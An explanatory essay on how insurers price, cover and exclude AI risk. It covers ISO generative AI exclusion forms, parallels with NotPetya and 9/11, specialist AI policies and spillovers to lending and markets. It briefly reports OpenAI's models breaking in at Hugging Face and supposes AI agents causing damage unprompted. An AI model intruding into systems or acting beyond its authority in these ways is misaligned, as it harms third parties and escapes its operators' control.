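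Each year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and requires all but the smallest insurers of terrorism risk to estimate their losses from it. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* reports that the 2026 scenario begins with terrorists blowing up a fuel-laden cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia. This would test insurers' exposure to the buildings AI depends on, but not to a model that gives thousands of companies the same wrong answer. In January 2026, a British parliamentary committee called for modelling of AI scenarios in financial services.

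The largest figures come from studies of cyber attacks. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a major attack on a financial payment system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion. They compared economic output after such an attack with a forecast of normal growth, so the figure measures lost output and is a poor guide to insurance claims. Trout and colleagues' worst case for the American economy draws partly on a 2015 study of a cyber attack on the power grid. AI might cause damage on that scale, but these studies cannot show how likely that is.

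Trout and colleagues urge risk-modelling firms to start developing formal AI scenarios that estimate the largest probable loss (the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years) and show how it would spread between companies. According to the reinsurance publication Artemis, CyberCube has similarly asked modellers to explicitly represent shared dependence on computing, cloud and model providers.

### What could keep the claims apart

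Back-up providers would probably help most in an outage. Trout and colleagues say most application developers keep a second provider ready, although they cite no survey for this. They also say each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. But a back-up is useful only if somebody notices the problem. A company will switch quickly when a model stops answering, but may keep using one that gives confident wrong answers. If thousands of companies switched in the same hour, they could also overload the remaining providers.

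Fast repairs shorten the period in which losses build up. Asbestos produced claims for decades after insurers had sold the policies, but a hidden flaw in an AI agent has less time to cause harm because developers replace much of the underlying technology every few months. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update in about a week. However, being able to update every customer at once also let CrowdStrike's mistake spread. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Repairs also can't undo a court ruling, and developers can't update copies of an open model that customers run on their own computers.

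Low limits reduce an insurer's total loss but don't make each dollar of cover cheaper. If the insurer in the worked example cut its limits from $10 million to $1 million, the shared failure would cost it $1 billion instead of $10 billion. The premium would fall to about $89,000, which is still almost 9% of the limit. Insurers that explicitly cover AI keep limits in the tens of millions of dollars, and some exclude large outages at AI providers. Neither measure reduces losses from silent cover, where insurers set the limits with other risks in mind.

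Software contracts often cap what a vendor must pay its customers. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions of dollars. Gallagher Re warns that similar contracts leave businesses that use AI exposed when a model fails. The caps reduce the largest possible claim against an AI developer, which helps the developer's insurer. But the developer's customers and their insurers can then recover little of what they lose. An insurer with thousands of such customers could lose more because of the caps, even if it has never sold a policy to an AI company.

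## How insurers are removing AI from their policies

An insurer that never meant to cover AI can stop covering it by adding an exclusion to its ordinary policies. American insurers have had standard wording for this since January 2026, and state regulators have rejected very little of it. So far few insurers seem to be attaching it to policies, but others could start at any renewal, and a frightening AI failure would give them a reason.

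### From a standard form to a customer's policy

Most American insurers base their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that ISO forms underpin about 82% of American property and casualty policies, so one new form can reach most of the market. Insurers asked for a way to exclude generative AI, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from an association of independent insurance agents. ISO published the exclusion forms in July 2025 and proposed a start date of 1 January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes them as part of a batch that also included new exclusions for assault and human trafficking.

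An insurer that wants to use an exclusion form files it with the regulator in each state. In some states the form counts as approved unless the regulator rejects it within a set time. The insurer then decides which customers will get the exclusion when they renew. In *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026), the law firm Haynes Boone advises customers to object, but their chances of success depend partly on how much the insurer values their business.

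Because customers renew on different dates, an insurer that added an exclusion to every renewal from 1 January would reach about half its customers by the end of June and the last of them in December. Reinsurers could speed this up by excluding AI from their own contracts, which would push insurers to pass the exclusion on to customers, as happened with the war in Ukraine in January 2023.

### What the wordings remove

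Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how thick the beams of a deck should be and follows its wrong answer. A year after the builder finishes the job, the deck collapses and injures a guest, who sues. The builder's cover depends on which wording the insurer has attached:

- **CG 40 47**, ISO's broadest form, removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (wrongs such as libel) arising out of generative AI. The insurer would not pay the guest's claim.
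- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury, so the insurer would still pay the guest. If the builder had published an AI-written advertisement that falsely accused a rival of using rotten timber, the insurer would not pay for the rival's libel suit.
- **CG 35 08** goes with a separate form that covers harm from a firm's products and finished work. A builder who relied on that form would have no cover for the guest's injury, because the job was already complete.
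- **W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion** applies to professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies, so it would not affect the guest's claim on a general liability policy. But if the homeowner sued over the faulty design, and the builder claimed on a professional liability policy, Berkley could refuse to pay.

Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", no matter who used it. A builder might lose cover because a supplier had used AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion also applies to claims that a policyholder failed to spot AI content from somebody else, or had poor internal rules on AI.

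ISO's forms cover only generative AI, which they define as a system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code. It can be unclear whether a system fits this definition. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. An insurer might argue that a "pass" verdict is a response. The manufacturer would reply that sorting good products from bad generates nothing. Berkley's wording would avoid this dispute because it is not limited to generative AI.

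Insurers and policyholders are also likely to dispute how much AI must contribute to a loss before an exclusion applies. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, points out that a contractor could lose cover after using AI for only one estimate or design decision. The builder could argue that the real cause was a failure to check the beams, a mistake any careless builder might have made without a chatbot. Some insurers have tried to prevent that argument. Policyholder Pulse reports that Hamilton Insurance Group has used an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that there was no leading case yet on how courts would read these exclusions.

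Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, defends them by arguing that without an exclusion, underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. That is a fair point about a company selling an AI medical adviser, but it is less persuasive for the builder, whose work was risky before chatbots existed and whose insurer already charges for the risk of collapsing decks. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a similar objection from Nick Studer, who runs the risk business of the insurance broker Marsh. Studer says that where AI merely changes how an existing kind of accident happens, it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes.

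### Permission to exclude and actual use

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. A year earlier there were none. But an insurer that files one form in every state creates about 50 records. The records in force average fewer than 50 per state, and one insurer may account for several of those by filing forms for different types of policy. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the same count, but the count cannot support the title's claim, because one record could affect thousands of customers or none.

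The count also misses some exclusions because surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary insurers decline, generally do not have to file their wording. In *AI liability in casualty*, a discussion among liability specialists at the reinsurance broker Howden Re, Josh Everdell says that most of the movement on exclusions is in surplus lines and excess insurance.

Published approval rates differ widely. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests by insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found an approval rate of just over 41%, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Insuraviews also put the rejection rate below 1%, so the most likely explanation is that more than half of the filings it examined were still awaiting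 a decision. Among filings with a decision, approvals would then outnumber rejections by more than 40 to one. Regulators objected to some filings for reasons including vague definitions, overly broad wording and conflicts with new state AI laws.

About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews found applied to umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the policy beneath them. Suppose a firm has $1 million of general liability cover and a $10 million excess policy on top. If only the excess insurer excludes AI, the firm still has a certificate for its basic policy, but its cover for an AI accident falls from $11 million to $1 million.

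Insurers appear to be using the exclusions less than the filings suggest. In June, *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (Insurance Insider, 2026) reported that market participants did not often see American insurers or reinsurers using them. Lam said in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not address AI. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. That prediction was almost certainly wrong, although nobody has published a count of policies that contain the exclusions.

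Competition seems to be the main reason insurers have held back. Liability insurance has been a soft market, meaning insurers have plenty of capacity and compete for customers, so an insurer that excludes a tool its customers use daily may lose them to a rival. That restraint could disappear after a large AI loss. If several big insurers attached the exclusion in the same month, customers would have fewer places to go, and each insurer would risk losing fewer of them by doing the same. Seven insurers account for more than 60% of the generative AI filings in the Insuraviews data, so the decision lies with a fairly small group.

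### What to expect in January 2027

Many insurers and reinsurers renew contracts on 1 January. Howden Re expects a growing number of insurers to add exclusions for generative AI and AI agents to their general liability policies at the 2027 renewal. This forecast is about insurers' wording, not reinsurers' demands. Howden Re also expects American insurers to move from monitoring AI risk to charging for it. It is paid to arrange reinsurance, so it has a commercial interest in persuading insurers that their exposure is about to change.

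There is much less public information about reinsurers themselves. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says only that they may seek to exclude AI risks or attach conditions to them, according to Reinsurance News. Some reinsurers are taking on more of the risk. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) lists Swiss Re and Greenlight Re among the companies backing Armilla, which sells insurance only for AI. There is no public sign that reinsurers have made a market-wide demand like the one they made over Ukraine. But reinsurance contracts are private, and their terms could tighten before customers saw any change in their own policies.

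London insurers have moved more slowly than those in the United States. David Powell of the Lloyd's Market Association told Insurance Insider that the association was waiting for insurers to ask it for AI wording. George Harris Hughes of Howden Re thinks much of what people call AI liability in London "is really just negligence with an AI label on it". In the European Union, a new directive will treat software, including AI, as a product from 9 December 2026. Product liability insurers could then face claims they did not expect when they set their prices.

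### Whether generative AI is insurable at all

Insurers have a checklist for deciding whether they can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria in 1982, and Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives. Their conclusions were:

| Criterion | Verdict on generative AI |
|---|---|
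| **Actuarial** | |
| Losses occur at random | Hard to establish, because nobody has systematically validated the systems |
| Largest possible loss is manageable | Faulty or malicious code could cause massive disruption, and failures in health care or finance could be very costly |
| Average loss is moderate | Potentially high, including fines and damage to reputation |
| Losses are frequent enough to measure | Hard to estimate now, but probably frequent enough in the medium term |
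| Insurer and customer have similar information | Insurers struggle to check the risk, customers may neglect safety, and riskier customers may buy more cover |
| **Market** | |
| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Charges for uncertainty may be too high for smaller firms |
| Limits are acceptable | Insurers may hesitate to offer high ones |
| **Societal** | |
| Cover fits public policy | Harmful or biased content may make some cover less acceptable to policymakers |
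| Cover is legal | Changing laws make it hard to define what insurers may cover |

Jia and colleagues grade each criterion as posing minimal challenges, posing some challenges, or violating insurability under traditional insurance models, though they describe these grades as subjective. Only actuarial criteria receive the worst grade. In their view, the size and unpredictability of losses might make generative AI uninsurable, but the law and the likely price do not. They conclude that insurers can cover these risks with specialised policies and better ways of assessing them.

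A survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance, across six countries, found that more than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Demand was stronger among firms that had already suffered severe AI failures, so the customers most eager to buy could be the ones most likely to claim. An exclusion protects an insurer from this problem at little cost, whereas a specialist who sells AI cover has to inspect each applicant.

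### How NotPetya ended silent cyber cover

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion on its property insurance. Insurers refused to pay, arguing that Russia had launched the attack and that the policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. Property insurers had covered this kind of loss without charging for the risk of a worldwide cyber attack, and their old war exclusion did not remove that coverage.

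In July 2019, Lloyd's told its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020 and to the last types of cover from 2021. Insurers could either exclude cyber losses or expressly include them, and many chose to exclude them. Customers turned to separate cyber policies, which now bring in more than $15 billion of premiums a year, according to Insurance Insider.

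Insurers and regulators had begun to address cyber risk in ordinary policies before NotPetya. ISO introduced an exclusion for data breaches in American general liability policies in 2014, and British regulators consulted on silent cyber cover in late 2016. The attack then led to large claims on policies that were not written to cover cyberattacks, and Lloyd's had the authority to order its whole market to respond. Even so, rewriting the policies took about four years.

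Insurers would start further ahead with AI than they did with cyber risk, at least in the United States, because they already have standard wording and regulators' permission to exclude it. After a large loss, they could begin at the next renewal. But AI would be harder to remove cleanly. Insurance Insider notes that a cyber loss is a distinct event, such as a ransomware attack, while an AI output becomes part of the company's own conduct when the company uses it to give advice or hire someone. Customers would also have fewer alternatives. Separate cyber policies were already on sale when ISO addressed cyber risk in general liability cover, but Rosanes reported in August 2026 that no admitted insurer, meaning one with a state licence, offered a policy to replace the AI cover the new forms remove.

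### Whether the incidents of 2026 moved the market

Insurers began asking for AI exclusions in August 2025, well before newer models caused alarm. Through July 2026, monthly filings peaked at 413 in February, two months before Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. The lack of a later peak is only weak evidence that Mythos had no effect, because the filings mostly concern general liability and a model that helps hackers would worry cyber insurers more.

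Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting an exclusion for AI agents, which could appear in policies in January. OpenAI did not disclose its models' break-in at Hugging Face until 21 July, so the disclosure did not prompt the work. Verisk may have been responding to a gap in the existing American forms. An underwriter in Britain told Insurance Insider in June that those forms dealt with chatbots but did not effectively address agents, the fastest-growing use of AI. Insurers could argue that the forms already apply, since most agents run on models that generate text, but they might prefer not to leave that to a court.

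Cyber policies have changed less than one might expect. Fenwick calls them the most stable source of cover for AI risks, and says some insurers have added wording confirming that they cover AI-driven attacks and fraud with faked voices or video. In October, after the Mythos and OpenAI announcements, *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026) reported an argument by the head of cyber at the insurer HSB for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber cover. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, says insurers are also moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies, but does not link the caps to an incident. There is little public evidence that cyber prices rose because of either event.

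Insurers may have lost too little money to react. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" from AI. Marsh is the biggest insurance broker and wants its clients to keep broad cover, so it has a reason to play down claims, but large ones would be hard to hide from its rivals. The break-in also looked like an ordinary hack to the victim, and cyber insurers already charge for that risk.

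Alternatively, insurers may have changed their minds but not yet had a chance to act. A cyber policy that started in June 2026 keeps its terms until June 2027. The January renewals will be a better test, particularly if cyber insurers start to exclude damage by AI agents that nobody told to attack. An increase in general liability exclusions alone would be weak evidence of a change, because insurers were already preparing those.

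### What a business can buy instead

Affirmative AI cover comes from a few specialists and some large insurers. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The products differ a good deal in what they pay for:

- Munich Re's aiSure can pay a business for its own financial losses when an AI system performs badly, without anyone having to sue. Munich Re's experts examine the model and base the price on its error rate.
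- Armilla covers legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, including when it invents facts.
- Testudo covers businesses that use other companies' generative AI, including for injury, property damage, libel and copyright claims. It will not insure AI developers or firms that modify a foundation model.
- Apollo, a Lloyd's insurer, offers general and product liability cover to AI developers, and a separate product to AI users whose existing policies might not pay.

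The builder with the collapsed deck could probably find suitable cover if an insurer were willing to inspect how a small firm uses chatbots. Large defendants would struggle to find enough. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* puts Wolf River Electric's libel claim against Google at $110 million, more than twice the highest limit on offer.

Some additions to ordinary policies cover less than their names suggest. QBE will pay fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy's limit, according to Tom's Hardware. On a policy with a $10 million limit, that is $250,000. Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers at once, which are the ones insurers fear most.

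Bill Pieroni of the technology company DXC expects the market for standalone AI insurance to reach $1 billion of premiums by 2029. One shared failure costing $10 billion, as in the earlier example of 1,000 firms that rely on one model, would use up ten years of premiums at that level. Specialist insurers can replace cover for a single firm's own mistakes, but they could not take over all the AI risk that ordinary policies now cover without naming it.

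### How AI cover differs from war-risk cover for ships

In 2026, ship insurers responded to attacks within days, while AI insurers barely reacted to AI incidents. The size of the losses explains part of the difference, and the design of the two markets explains much of the rest.

| | War-risk cover for ships | AI risk in business policies |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Three to seven days | Usually the next renewal, up to a year away |
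| Visibility of the risk | Attacks make the news, and insurers know each ship's owner, flag and cargo | Errors can go unnoticed for months, and insurers often do not know which models a customer uses |
| Geography | A list of dangerous waters | None |
| Depth of the market | Up to $200 million for one ship and its liabilities from a single group of insurers | Up to $50 million from specialists |
| Return after a shock | Prices can start to fall within weeks | Probably years, and perhaps as a separate policy |

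Shipowners learn from a cancellation notice that their cover is changing, while a business could easily miss a new AI exclusion among dozens of pages at renewal. But annual policies give firms more time to respond than shipowners get. A firm whose policy renews in October has most of a year after a January incident to find a specialist insurer or prepare to bear the risk itself.

Ship insurers can isolate a danger by area. In the Red Sea, they charged Saudi-linked tankers about ten times as much as other ships, and owners could avoid the charge by sailing elsewhere. The CG 40 47 exclusion, by contrast, treats the builder's chatbot and a hospital's diagnostic system alike. Insurers could instead exclude only particular models or uses. The Insuraviews presenters expect some insurers to restore cover for AI that the customer discloses and the insurer can audit, which would work rather like a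 shipowner paying an additional premium to enter a listed area.

The small number of specialists is a weakness after a shock. Armilla can offer high limits because a handful of insurers and reinsurers back it, so the supply of cover could shrink quickly if one or two of them withdrew. In the Gulf, by contrast, many insurers competed to sell war insurance, and new groups added capacity while attacks continued.

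War-risk insurers can return to the market a week later by quoting a lower price on the same policy. But an insurer that has excluded AI must decide to remove the exclusion, justify that to its reinsurers and set a price, usually for a year at a time. Competition could still lead insurers to drop their exclusions if rivals that keep covering AI win customers and suffer few claims. Insurers have so far left most of these exclusions unused.

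## How lost cover would reach loans, projects and share prices

If insurers stopped covering AI under their ordinary policies after a bad failure, firms would notice first in their contracts, because many loans and leases require insurance. Insurers are also large investors, and might have to sell assets if they ran short of capital. Investors could also value AI companies less, whether or not any insurer had paid a claim. The evidence is strongest for the effect on contracts, and most of it comes from the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A fall in share prices could do the most damage, but it depends least on insurance.

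### Airlines after 11 September 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, war cover cost airlines about 2 cents per passenger, according to FlightGlobal. On 17 September 2001, insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling cover for liability from acts of war. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, dates the cancellation to 24 September.

Insurers offered replacement cover at $1.25 per passenger, but it covered only $50 million of harm to third parties. The banks and leasing companies that owned or financed the aircraft required at least $1 billion, so an airline that bought the replacement would still have broken its contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance* (2014) explains that airlines generally cannot operate without war cover because of such requirements.

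Flights continued because most governments agreed to cover liability above $50 million, at a cost of $7.50 per departure. The insurers' own surcharge came to about $188 on a plane with 150 passengers. Trout and colleagues write that the loss of cover grounded commercial aviation, but according to FlightGlobal, a complete grounding "appeared imminent" until governments stepped in. American aircraft had stopped flying for two days, but that was before insurers gave notice. The episode shows how quickly contract terms can turn an insurer's notice into a threat to a whole industry, but not how much damage a grounding would have done.

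When private cover returned, the American insurer AIG sold a $1 billion policy for roughly $3.10 per passenger and later $2.25, more than 100 times the old price. Most American airlines were still buying government cover in 2013, but Congress had capped its price, so this is weak evidence of how long private insurers took to regain confidence.

The Gulf War of 1991 is a better test of whether airlines stop flying because they lack insurance or because they fear the danger. In January, the war premium for a flight to or from Israel rose from $6,000 to $125,000, and two large American airlines, TWA and Pan Am, suspended their flights there. According to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, a smaller carrier, Tower Air, kept flying from Israel twice a week with government insurance. Cover therefore mattered to at least one airline willing to accept the danger. But Tower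 was also carrying American troops and supplies to the region, so it had an unusual reason to be there.

### Buildings without terrorism cover

Property owners lost their cover more slowly. Before the attacks, ordinary policies covered terrorism at no extra charge, much as many policies now cover AI. Woodall reported in *Terrorism Insurance* (2002), a briefing for Congress, that about 70% of the reinsurance contracts in force on 11 September expired on 1 January 2002. Reinsurers left terrorism out of most of the new contracts.

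Insurers then asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism too. By 22 February, 45 states had approved standard exclusion wording from the Insurance Services Office, which also wrote the 2025 forms for generative AI. If an attack caused more than $25 million of insured damage, an insurer using the wording would pay nothing, not even the first $25 million. The five states that had not approved the wording made up more than 35% of the commercial insurance market, so many owners kept some cover for longer.

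Hillman (2002), in *Terrorism Insurance*, testimony by a GAO official, described what happened to firms whose lenders wanted the missing cover:

| Firm | Best offer of terrorism cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of more than 100 buildings, with over 30 lenders | $75 million for $1.125 million, too little to rebuild any one of them | Expected to be in technical default when its policy expired |
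| Buyer of a large property | $300 million for $6 million | Could not afford it, and the purchase fell through |
| Owner of an office building on the East Coast | Far less than the lender required, for $800,000 | Lender refused a mortgage, despite 20 years of guaranteed income |
| Builder of a 30-storey apartment block in New York | None | Bank would not finance construction |
| Owners of a large Midwestern shopping mall | $100 million for $750,000, bought by the lender | Lender demanded the money, and the owners went to court |

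The $6 million quote was 2% of the property's value, a fair price only if the chance of total destruction was about one in 50 each year. It was also eight times the buyer's budget for all the building's insurance. The owner of the East Coast office building had previously paid $60,000, less than 0.1% of the amount insured, for $80 million of cover that included terrorism.

GAO could not check every case, and the firms spoke anonymously. Many of them also stood to gain if Congress agreed to share the cost of terrorism insurance. Hillman said the examples did not allow definitive conclusions about the economy.

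The mall's lender argued that a policy excluding terrorism broke a general requirement for "all-risk" insurance. The mall owners replied that nobody could make them buy insurance that was not on sale, and a court temporarily stopped the lender from collecting the $750,000. Similarly, if a company's loan agreement requires liability insurance without mentioning AI, its lender could still object to a new AI exclusion.

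### How much lending stopped

Banks reported less disruption than property owners did. In April 2002, the Federal Reserve's *Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey* asked 56 large American banks and 21 branches and agencies of foreign banks about terrorism insurance, focusing on landmark buildings and their neighbours, stadiums and big shopping malls. Almost three-quarters of the American banks required terrorism cover on fewer than 10% of their loans for such properties. Of those that had received new applications since the attacks, 90% said they were rejecting about the same share as before.

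Banks also preferred relaxing their conditions to enforcing them. If a borrower could not find the required cover, American banks said they would most probably ask for more collateral and accept partial insurance. Foreign banks were more likely to raise the interest rate or fees, and four said they would very probably call in the loan or refuse to renew it. Woodall similarly found that banks were charging some uninsured customers more but had not stopped lending to them.

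The survey helps to separate the effect of lost insurance from the effects of the recession and fear. On balance, more than 30% of American banks reported weaker demand for commercial property loans. But when the Federal Reserve asked about landmark and other busy properties, almost 80% said that unaffordable terrorism insurance had made little or no difference to demand. Only four American banks thought it had reduced demand substantially.

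Property owners reported larger losses. *RER Says Development Losses Total $10.5B* (2002) describes a survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, an industry lobby group, that put the cost to property developments at $10.5 billion, up from an earlier estimate of $8.5 billion. Losses on offices were three times those on shops and apartment blocks. The group was campaigning for federal terrorism insurance, and some of the projects it counted were only delayed.

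Even if all $10.5 billion was lost for good, it would be about $19 billion in 2026 dollars, or about a fifth of what the attacks cost beyond lives and property ($94 billion by Trout and colleagues' figures). This fits the paper's view that fear did most of the economic damage. The comparison leaves out the cost of more expensive insurance and of projects the survey missed.

Both the banks and the property owners could be right. Missing cover was a serious problem for a small number of valuable buildings in big cities, and it mattered more for new deals than for existing loans. A bank gains little by calling in a healthy borrower's loan, but it can decline a new one. After an AI failure, firms trying to borrow or sign their first contract with a large customer would probably have the most trouble.

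### Bonds that depended on one building

Bond investors are harder to negotiate with than a bank. Banks often sell their commercial mortgages to investors as mortgage-backed securities, bonds that pay out as the buildings' owners repay their loans. Credit-rating agencies grade the bonds, and investors usually want a higher return when the grade is lower.

In June 2002, Moody's warned that it might downgrade 14 of these deals because the buildings' terrorism cover had expired, would soon expire or was too small. Eleven of them depended on a single office property. *CMBS Downgrades Imminent, Terrorism Ins. Pressure Mounts* (2002) valued the 14 deals under review at about $5 billion, while Inman News' *Terrorism Reinsurance Backstop Needed* (2002) gave the mortgage bankers' figure of $7 billion. According to *MBA Condemns Absence of Terrorism Insurance Following Fitch Downgrades* (2002), Fitch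 downgraded $54 million of bonds backed by an office complex in Rockville, Maryland, by one notch, and also downgraded bonds tied to the Houston Galleria. *Terrorism Strikes Again* (2002) reported that Moody's had downgraded bonds tied to a New York tower, 1211 Avenue of the Americas.

Standard & Poor's, the third big agency, refused to downgrade any existing deal over terrorism insurance. According to Insurance Journal, the agency thought there was too little data to measure the risk to a particular deal "in an accurate and nonarbitrary manner". The agencies reached opposite decisions about much the same risk, as insurers do when they cannot estimate a probability.

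Lost cover was not the only reason for the downgrades. The Rockville complex, let almost entirely to the federal government until 2010, had never had terrorism insurance, so Fitch must have changed its mind about the danger or about how much insurance mattered.

Some bond ratings recovered once cover returned, which is the best evidence that cover itself mattered. In November 2002, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, and owners could buy cover again. National Mortgage News' *Terror-Linked CMBS Deals Upgraded* reported that Moody's then restored the original ratings of 12 classes of bonds it had downgraded that September. The threat of terrorism had probably changed little in those few months. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2004) found that the law had improved ratings most for bonds that relied on one property. Bonds backed by many kinds of building had suffered smaller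 downgrades, because one attack could not destroy all the buildings.

The scale was modest, however. GAO reported surveys in which only 10% to 30% of commercial policyholders bought terrorism cover once insurers had to offer it. Most businesses evidently thought they could do without it, and their lenders did not insist on it.

### When insurers have to sell

Insurers invest premiums until claims are due, and regulators generally require more capital for risky investments than for safe ones. An insurer short of capital can therefore meet its requirement by selling shares and buying government bonds.

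Suppose an insurer must hold $1.05 billion of capital and has $2 billion, about 190% of its requirement, like the average British insurer. A loss of $500 million would leave it with 143%, and it wouldn't have to sell anything. A loss of $1.1 billion would leave it $150 million short. If the rules require 30 cents of capital for each dollar of shares and nothing for government bonds, the insurer could close the gap by selling $500 million of shares and buying government bonds.

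Markets could easily absorb one such sale. But if many insurers sold similar assets in the same week, prices would fall, other owners of those assets would lose capital, and some of them might have to sell too.

The aftermath of the 2001 attacks offers little support for this fear. Hillman put insurers' losses from the World Trade Center at about $50 billion, two-thirds of which fell on reinsurers. Yet Woodall reports that reinsurers had raised about $25 billion by December, from investors who hoped to earn 25% to 30% a year. An insurer that can raise money by selling new shares has less need to sell its investments.

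Despite the new money, reinsurers dropped terrorism cover on 1 January because, as Hillman explained, they believed that nobody could estimate how often attacks would happen or how much they would cost. Uncertainty seems to have done more than lost capital to end the cover, and the same pattern is more likely for AI.

Raising money would be harder if an AI failure also caused a stock market crash. The insurer in the example could lose $1.1 billion: $200 million in AI claims and $900 million from a 30% fall in its $3 billion of shares. Trout and colleagues point out that even insurers with no AI customers would lose money on their investments. Forced selling is therefore more likely to deepen a fall in the market than to start one.

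### Who bears the loss when insurers don't

Insurers can reduce their exposure to AI by excluding it or keeping coverage limits low. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Once in customers' policies, these exclusions would protect insurers' capital fairly well, but they would leave the losses with firms that are often less able to bear them.

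Suppose a shared AI model fails and 1,000 firms each lose $10 million. If their insurance paid in full, insurers and reinsurers around the world would share the $10 billion loss. If their policies excluded AI, the firms would bear it themselves. A firm with $8 million of its own capital and a $20 million bank loan would lose all its capital and be $2 million short of what it owed. Across 1,000 such firms, owners would lose $8 billion and banks $2 billion, before counting lost jobs and the cost of 1,000 bankruptcies.

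Hillman made the same argument about a second terrorist attack. Businesses, employees and lenders cannot spread losses among themselves as insurers do, so an uninsured attack could lead to bankruptcies, layoffs and loan defaults.

Liability caps would limit what the firms could recover from AI vendors, and CSIS expects some of the loss to reach consumers. Even a firm with cover can face a large gap if its policy limit is low. EconoFact reports that in 2025 a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million to the victims of a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. A company with a $50 million policy would have to pay more than $190 million of such an award itself.

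Big companies can often survive a large loss, as Delta Air Lines did after the CrowdStrike outage. So the credit losses from an AI failure would probably fall more heavily on the banks and funds that lend to smaller firms.

A careful lender would notice an AI exclusion before any failure but might charge little extra for it. If each firm in the example had a 1% chance of the $10 million loss every year, the bank's expected loss would be $20,000 a year, which an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest on the $20 million loan would cover. After one frightening event, a lender with little experience of AI might raise its estimate of the risk to 5.7%, like the insurer with a weak prior in the earlier example, and the extra interest would rise to nearly 0.6 points. Most firms could pay that. The greater danger is that some lenders would turn the firm away rather than estimate the risk.

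### How share prices could fall without a claim

Shareholders can lose far more than insurers. A share's price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, and an AI failure could change those expectations in a day. Governments might restrict a type of model, customers might postpone projects, and investors might conclude that competing models have the same flaw. Insurance would not normally pay for shareholders' losses, except through lawsuits in which they claim that a company misled them.

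Suppose investors value an AI company at $1 trillion and discount future profits at 8% a year. If a failure made them expect every dollar of profit to arrive two years later, the company's value would fall by about $143 billion, to $857 billion, even if the failure itself had cost only $10 million and no customer had cancelled a contract. Trout and colleagues suggest that a serious accident could set AI adoption back by a decade, as happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. A ten-year delay would reduce the company's value by 54%.

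Those are extreme cases, because most failures wouldn't delay the whole industry. Customers who lose confidence in one AI provider may move to another, whose shares would then gain some of what the first company's shares lost. A market-wide fall would need an event that made investors doubt AI in general.

Trout and colleagues report that a few AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Their share of the index's value is smaller, and that share determines how far the index would fall with them. If they made up 40% of the index and lost 20% of their value, the index would fall by 8%. If the index were worth $50 trillion, that would be a loss of $4 trillion.

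AI also supports the economy through construction. According to the same paper, technology companies were due to spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and by some estimates AI-related investment added more than one percentage point to American growth in 2025. Consumers spend only about $12 billion a year on AI services, but that figure understates demand because businesses buy AI too. According to a June 2026 Yahoo Finance headline in the paper's bibliography, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $47 billion a year.

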